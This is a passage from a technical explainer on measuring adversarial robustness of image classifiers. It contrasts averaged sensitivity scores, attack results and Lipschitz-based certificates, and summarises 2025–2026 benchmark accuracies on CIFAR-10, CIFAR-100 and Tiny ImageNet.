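A sensitivity score averaged over images can hide the images that are easiest to attack. Suppose two networks have a logit gap of 2 on each of 1,000 test images. For network A, the gradient of the gap has length 2 on every image. For network B, it has length 1 on 950 images and length 20 on the other 50.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient length | 2 | 1.95 |
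| Average squared gradient length | 4 | 20.95 |
| First-order distance, most images | 1 | 2 |
| First-order distance, steepest 5% | 1 | 0.1 |

B has the lower average gradient length and is more robust on most images, but a perturbation of length 0.1 can fool it on 5% of images. The average squared length, which S resembles, is higher for B because it gives more weight to images with long gradients. Neither average shows how many images are vulnerable. Researchers should report the distribution of the perturbation lengths needed to fool each network, or at least the share of images for which that length is below a relevant limit.

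### Estimates, failed attacks and certificates

Estimates, attacks and certificates give different kinds of evidence about adversarial robustness, but they can look alike in a table of results. An estimate, such as the logit gap divided by the length of its gradient, can be too high or too low. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but other perturbations may still work when an attack fails. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the predicted class.

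*LiST* summarizes how the last two are related. For the same network, images and limit,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\le\text{true robust accuracy}\le\text{accuracy under attack}$$

If a network has a certified accuracy of 50% and keeps 65% under attack, its true robust accuracy lies between these values. A better proof can narrow this range from below, and a better attack from above. The choice of test also affects the measured accuracy. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced version of AutoAttack on a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point above those on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks.

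A certificate based on the Lipschitz constant requires an upper bound on that constant. Putting the steepest slope found by a search into the same formula gives only an estimate. For the ten-layer network where simulated annealing found a slope only a third as steep as the maximum, the supposedly safe radius would be almost three times too large.

The bound also has to hold throughout the region the certificate covers. If the formula gives a radius of 0.35 but the local Lipschitz bound holds only within a distance of 0.2, the certificate extends only to 0.2, because the network might be steeper farther out. At every radius Xu and Sivaranjani tested on MNIST, a robustly trained network had lower local bounds than an ordinary one, and attacks succeeded on it less often.

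Some proofs cover changes to the features inside a network rather than to the pixels. Xu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Conv-Reluplex*, checked the fully connected part of a convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits. For one image of a 6, they proved that the class stays the same if each feature entering that part changes by at most 0.2. With a limit of 0.3, the network could classify it as a 5. But the filters may turn a small change in the pixels into a larger change in the features. For instance, if a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights of 1, raising every pixel by 0.03 raises its output by 0.27, which is more than the 0.2 covered by the proof.

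A low Lipschitz bound also does not guarantee useful certificates. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trained a network with a fixed Lipschitz bound to label every pixel of an image as accurately as possible. The network's decisions were too brittle to certify at any meaningful perturbation size. The certified radius depends on the logit gap as well as the bound, and training for accuracy alone does little to widen that gap.

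### Robust and certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, reports that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is about 74% when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, the usual limit for this benchmark. Training that network took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A trend fitted to such networks levels off at around 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. The network is a WideResNet, which is convolutional, but it was trained adversarially, so its accuracy is little evidence about plain convolutional networks.

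Most robust networks score well below that record. The networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) selected for comparison had 27% to 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, and 82% to 94% without an attack. On CIFAR-100, they had 16% to 54% under attack and 79% to 95% without.

Certified accuracies usually refer to l2 limits. The table gives results that *LipNeXt* (2026) lists for earlier networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds.

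| Method and images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| SLL, CIFAR-100 | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| BRONet, Tiny ImageNet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

*LipNeXt* reports higher values for its own networks in every case except CIFAR-10 at 108/255, where AOL has the higher value. At that radius, the best method in the comparison gives no guarantee for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, generated training images can add up to eight percentage points. In one study of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five.

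The 74% accuracy under attack and the 49% certified accuracy come from different networks and different perturbation limits, so they don't bound the same quantity. An l2 limit of 108/255 allows a perturbation of length 0.42, while an l∞ limit of 8/255 allows a length of 1.74 if all 3,072 values change by the full amount. But the l2 limit lets a single value change by 0.42, which the l∞ limit forbids. To compare certified accuracy with accuracy under attack, researchers have to measure both on the same network with the same limit.

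### What to infer from a score

A low S or Jacobian norm means that small random noise changes the measured output little, on average, around the tested images. If the network is also accurate and has large logit gaps at those images, noise of that size will rarely change its answers. A low score is not evidence that the network will work well in fog or with a new camera. An unusually low score can also mean that the network fails to react when the class really changes, or that its gradients are zero only because of rounding, so both need checking.

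A high sensitivity score can come from large logits, from a few images where the network's output changes steeply, or from decision boundaries that lie close to most images. Dividing each image's logit gap by the norm of the gap's gradient removes the effect of large logits and estimates the image's distance to the boundary. Checking the images individually shows whether a few of them cause the high score. If the estimated distances are short for many images, an attack can confirm the weakness, because each success proves that a particular image is vulnerable.

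If a fully connected and a convolutional network are tested on the same images at the same pixel scale, their sensitivity scores show which network's output changes more under the perturbation tested. The scores rank adversarial robustness only if the networks' logit gaps and worst-case directions support the same order. A firm ranking at a given perturbation limit requires one network's certified accuracy to exceed the other's accuracy under attack, and it applies only within that limit. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, both kinds of network relied on the same simple cue and would fail without it.
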